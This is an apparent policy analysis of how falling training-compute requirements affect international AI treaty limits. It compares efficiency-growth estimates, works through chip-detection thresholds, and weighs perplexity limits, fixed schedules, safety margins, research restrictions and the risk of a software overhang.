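Some of the savings come from better training algorithms and data, together called software progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute as GPT-3, released five years earlier, but does far better on a broad test of knowledge.

Distillation can save even more compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the teacher's own training.

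A developer can also train a smaller model and use more compute each time someone runs it (inference), by having it reason for longer or try a problem many times. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari suggests that this might let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, match an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training. No existing legal threshold imposes any duty on inference.

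Heavy use of such a model still takes a lot of hardware. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that dangerous amounts of inference might require large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. Extra inference therefore weakens a cap on training more than it helps someone with a few hidden chips.

### How fast is the compute requirement falling?

According to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the standard estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who found in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in the first, largest stage of training had fallen about threefold a year. Their data ended in 2023. MIRI studied models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several levels of capability, it drew a trend line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The compute needed fell 16-fold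 a year on the median line and 60-fold a year by a weighted average.

Other estimates mostly fall in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into one capability scale and found that the compute needed falls sixfold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derived a yearly fall of about 3.5-fold from the length of the tasks models can complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates and got 2.5-fold, but gave most weight to the compute needed to run a model, not to train it.

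The last column of the table shows how long each rate would take to reduce a job for 10,000 chips to one for 1,000.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Time from 10,000 chips to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 | 2.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 1 year |
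| MIRI, expectation for the next year | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 9 months |

The ranges are so wide partly because companies rarely publish their training compute, so each line on such a graph may pass through only a handful of models. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from those two models would give an absurd result, with the compute needed falling by a factor of more than 200 million a year. Several of the estimates also share data, so their rough agreement on "several times a year" is weaker evidence than it seems.

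The estimates also measure different things. MIRI's figure is for matching an ability that some model already has, which developers can do partly by distilling that model. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, likewise notes that progress may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than it produces new ones. If no model yet has the ability a treaty is meant to prevent, developers have nothing to distill it from, and one of the lower rates may apply. Once one does, negotiators should plan for the higher rates.

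The compute needed for training may have started falling faster recently. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published on how well its models predict text from its own codebase. The models' error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. More compute also reduces this error, so better software can't explain the whole change. Still, a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed now looks like a low estimate, and a treaty that assumes it may overestimate how long its checks will last.

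### A worked example

Suppose a developer today needs 10,000 H100s for a month to train a model with some dangerous ability. At 40 percent utilization, that is about 10^25 FLOP. If the requirement falls threefold each year, the same ability takes:

| Years from now | H100s for one month | Training compute | What this means for inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10^25 FLOP | Satellites can usually find the site if nobody hides it |
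| 1 | 3,300 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | The site is below the size that satellites reliably find |
| 2 | 1,100 | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | The run is about to become legal under MIRI's draft |
| 4 | 120 | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | The chips fit in about one shipping container |
| 6 | 14 | 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP | The cluster is too small to need declaring under MIRI's draft |

Scher and Thiergart did the same calculation for past years and found that a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. If the compute needed for training fell tenfold each year, the site would shrink to 1,000 chips after one year and to fewer than 16 in less than three years.

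The power a building needs falls even faster than the number of H100-equivalents in it, because newer chips use less electricity for the same amount of computing. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028, the 1,100 H100-equivalents in the table would draw about half a megawatt. Inspectors would then have to find a building that uses as much power as a supermarket instead of one that uses as much as a paper mill.

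Barnett distinguishes two problems that this creates for a treaty. At monitored sites, developers can train dangerous models without exceeding the limit, so the parties have to lower it. Outside those sites, clusters too small to be monitored become large enough to train such models, and lowering the limit alone doesn't address them. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a dangerous model, Barnett thinks limits based on compute would probably become infeasible.

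### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the threshold at which a policy stops working. To see which policies fail first, they divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing the use of monitored chips to violate the treaty, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding undeclared existing chips.

They expect the monitoring of declared chips to keep working as the threshold falls, because inspectors watch each chip individually and can have the whole site switched off if they have doubts. Monitoring does get more expensive, because more owners have enough chips to break the treaty.

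Tracking new chips should also keep working, since inspectors can follow each one from the factory regardless of how many chips a violation takes. The weak point is secret factories, because inspectors couldn't track the chips they make. Today a plant that makes frontier AI chips is too large and complex to hide, but if simpler chips became good enough, a smaller plant might be able to make them. Even that plant would be bigger and easier to find than the data center using its chips, so the search for data centers would fail sooner.

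Finding undeclared chips becomes impractical first, because smaller sites leave fewer traces and many more ordinary buildings look like them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection stops working below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents for sites that nobody is hiding, though that figure rests on one small study.

If the tracking of new chips works, inspectors only have to find the chips that were hidden when the treaty began. That stock cannot grow, but it becomes more useful each year as training needs less compute. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, 1,000 hidden H100s could do after two years what 9,000 could do at the start. A gap in the first chip count that seems tolerable when states sign the treaty may therefore become too large later.

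Koopmanschap and Barten are probably too optimistic about declared sites. Compute accounting at a site with 10,000 H100s is already too imprecise to rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP. If the parties lowered the limit to 10^23 FLOP, the site could reach it in about seven hours. Inspectors could still switch the chips off or confirm that they run only approved models, but they could no longer permit training up to the limit and check compliance by counting compute. As the threshold falls, the treaty may therefore remain enforceable but no longer allow much of what it once did.

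### Who decides when to lower the number?

Inspectors can check a limit of 10^24 FLOP without knowing what any model can do. But whoever revises the limit has to judge capabilities, because they must decide which abilities are dangerous and estimate how much compute it would take to train a model with each one using the latest methods.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training compute would produce a particularly dangerous model, so they chose a low limit. They also expect models trained at the limit when the treaty begins to be more capable, potentially much more capable, than models trained with the same compute in 2025.

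The treaty's technical body can change the compute limit. Its tests of permitted models would give it some warning that declared training is becoming more efficient, but no warning about a secret project with better methods. To keep up with such methods, the body would need its own researchers to look for more efficient ways to train models. Because the treaty forbids everyone else to do this research, it would have to protect the laboratory where the body does it.

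These judgments can be rougher than those needed to accuse a state of a violation. If the compute requirement falls threefold a year, an estimate off by a factor of three sets the limit about a year too early or too late. But Barnett warns that there may be no visible point of no return, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it or translate test scores into a level of risk. Barnett therefore recommends that governments start tracking AI capabilities now and act before the evidence is clear.

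Politics could also delay a revision. The United States and China each have a veto over the technical body, so either could keep the limit unchanged while the danger grew.

The EU's experience is of limited help because its threshold is meant to pick out the most advanced models, which use more compute every year. According to Ansari, the AI Act lets officials update the threshold of 10^25 FLOP but contains no formula for doing so, and Erben and colleagues have recommended raising it to 10^26. A limit meant to keep a particular ability out of reach has to be lowered as training needs less compute.

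### Limiting what the model achieves

A treaty could avoid some revisions by limiting a property of the trained model instead of its compute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI companies to agree on safety standards based on perplexity. Better training methods lower perplexity, so a developer who found one would reach the limit with less compute and have to stop there.

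Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but explain how a developer could cheat. A very capable model could assign zero probability to the letter Z. Its measured perplexity on any text containing a Z would then be infinite, so it would pass. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they might have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. The limit would then need workload checks and capability judgments, and it would not cover hidden clusters that nobody can test.

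Perplexity also doesn't measure much of what happens after the first stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well. GPT-4o scored 127 on a general capability scale and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

### A schedule or a safety margin

The parties could instead agree in advance on how fast the limit falls. If MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP fell threefold a year, it would reach 10^23 after about two years and 10^22 after about four. Nobody would have to judge a model along the way, and neither country could veto a reduction, because stopping the decline would require the other's consent.

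The drawback is that negotiators have to guess how fast the compute requirement will fall. Suppose they choose threefold a year and the true rate is tenfold. After two years the limit has fallen by a factor of 9 and the requirement by a factor of 100, so the limit is 11 times too high. If the true rate is only 1.5-fold, the limit after two years is a quarter of what it needs to be, and the treaty bans harmless work. The limit on unmonitored hardware would have to fall too. At threefold a year, a limit of 16 H100s would drop to five after one year and to fewer than two after two years, and inspectors would then have to keep track of nearly every AI chip in the world.

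Another option is to start with a limit far below the danger. The time this buys depends on the rate:

*years bought = log(safety margin) ÷ log(yearly fall in compute needed)*

A hundredfold margin lasts about four years if the compute needed for training falls threefold a year, two years if it falls tenfold, and a year and a half if it falls twentyfold. MIRI's limit is roughly that far below the largest training runs, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. But it is also below the compute used to train smaller models that people already use, such as DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. From the first day, a wide margin therefore means forgoing useful models. It also makes the treaty harder to enforce from the first day, since smaller clusters can exceed a lower limit.

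### Limits on research

Limits on research are meant to slow software progress, whereas schedules and margins only adjust for it. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some such limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. If the limits halved the rate of progress on a logarithmic scale, the compute needed for training would fall about 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold, and every safety margin would last twice as long.

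Research limits are some of the hardest duties to verify because they depend on judgments about what a project is for. They would also have to cover data as well as algorithms. Epoch AI thinks most software progress may come from better data, including text generated by other models and practice tasks for reinforcement learning. A ban on new training algorithms would leave companies free to continue that work. A ban that also covered data would affect many more people, and inspectors would find it hard to tell banned work from ordinary work with data.

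Barnett notes that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research. Limits on training would then be less useful too, because a model that takes tens of thousands of chips to train can run on just a few. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and a state that deleted a model would have no way to prove to another that it had destroyed every copy.

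### The build-up of unused progress

A treaty that stops large training runs but allows research has another problem, which Lifland calls a "software overhang". Researchers keep finding better methods that nobody may yet use at full scale. If the limit lasts three years and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a developer who is then free to train can do as much with its old chips as it could have done with 27 times as many when the limit began. Capabilities could jump when the parties lift the limit or a state leaves the treaty. While the limit is in force, spies could also steal the methods for a secret project to use immediately.

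Pausing training may achieve little by itself. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to the first stage of training its next model, but it continued its research. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland reports a median estimate of only two to three days for the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities, based on the AI Futures Project's model, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Based on the same model, requiring developers to wait 14 days before using each new AI model for research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The comparison favors the waiting period because it would apply to every new model, while the training delay happened once. Both estimates have wide uncertainty.

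Larsen and colleagues do not think an overhang is a reason to reject training limits. A delay is still worthwhile unless the harm from the later burst of progress outweighs the benefit of the extra time, and the burst may never come if the limits last or the parties relax them gradually. They add that almost every way of slowing AI creates some potential for faster progress later. For example, companies that move compute from research to serving customers can move it back.

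The overhang could also be smaller than past rates suggest, because capping compute may itself slow software progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch from an older neural network design to the transformer, which today's chatbots use, and the other was a better balance between model size and data. Epoch AI reports that in the experiments, a modern transformer was 6 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most progress works this way, developers barred from training larger models will gain much less each year. The evidence is thin, however, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolates to runs 100,000 times larger.

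AI systems that do research could instead speed up efficiency progress. Tadepalli modeled AI progress with a fixed amount of compute and a fixed number of human researchers, and progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of simulations. Tadepalli does not treat that figure as a probability, and the model leaves out the shortage of compute for training and experiments that a treaty would create. The largest source of uncertainty in the result was the rate of efficiency progress, which negotiators would also need to know to set a schedule or a safety margin.
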